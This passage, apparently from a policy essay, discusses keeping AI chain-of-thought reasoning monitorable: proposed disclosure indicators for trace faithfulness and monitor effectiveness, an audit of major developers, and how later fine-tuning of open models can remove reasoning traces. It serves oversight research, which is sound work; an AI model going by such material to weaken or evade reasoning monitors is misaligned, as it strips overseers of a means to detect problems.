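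*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outside researchers access to reasoning traces and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the traces helps them. In its audit, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) adds that every leading developer should publish how its base models' skill at predicting text relates to what its models can do without written reasoning. That would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from a general rise in ability.

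A ban on stub traces would be too strict, because hybrid models learn their no-think mode from empty reasoning blocks. Korbak and colleagues also caution that firm commitments to keep traces as they are could rule out training that improves alignment. A rule requiring developers to measure the effect on monitorability and justify any loss would still allow both kinds of training.

Even a good rule of this kind would bind only the company that adopts it. A system card describes the model as its developer released it. A business that later fine-tunes an open model on its own answer-only data can remove the reasoning traces without breaking any pledge.
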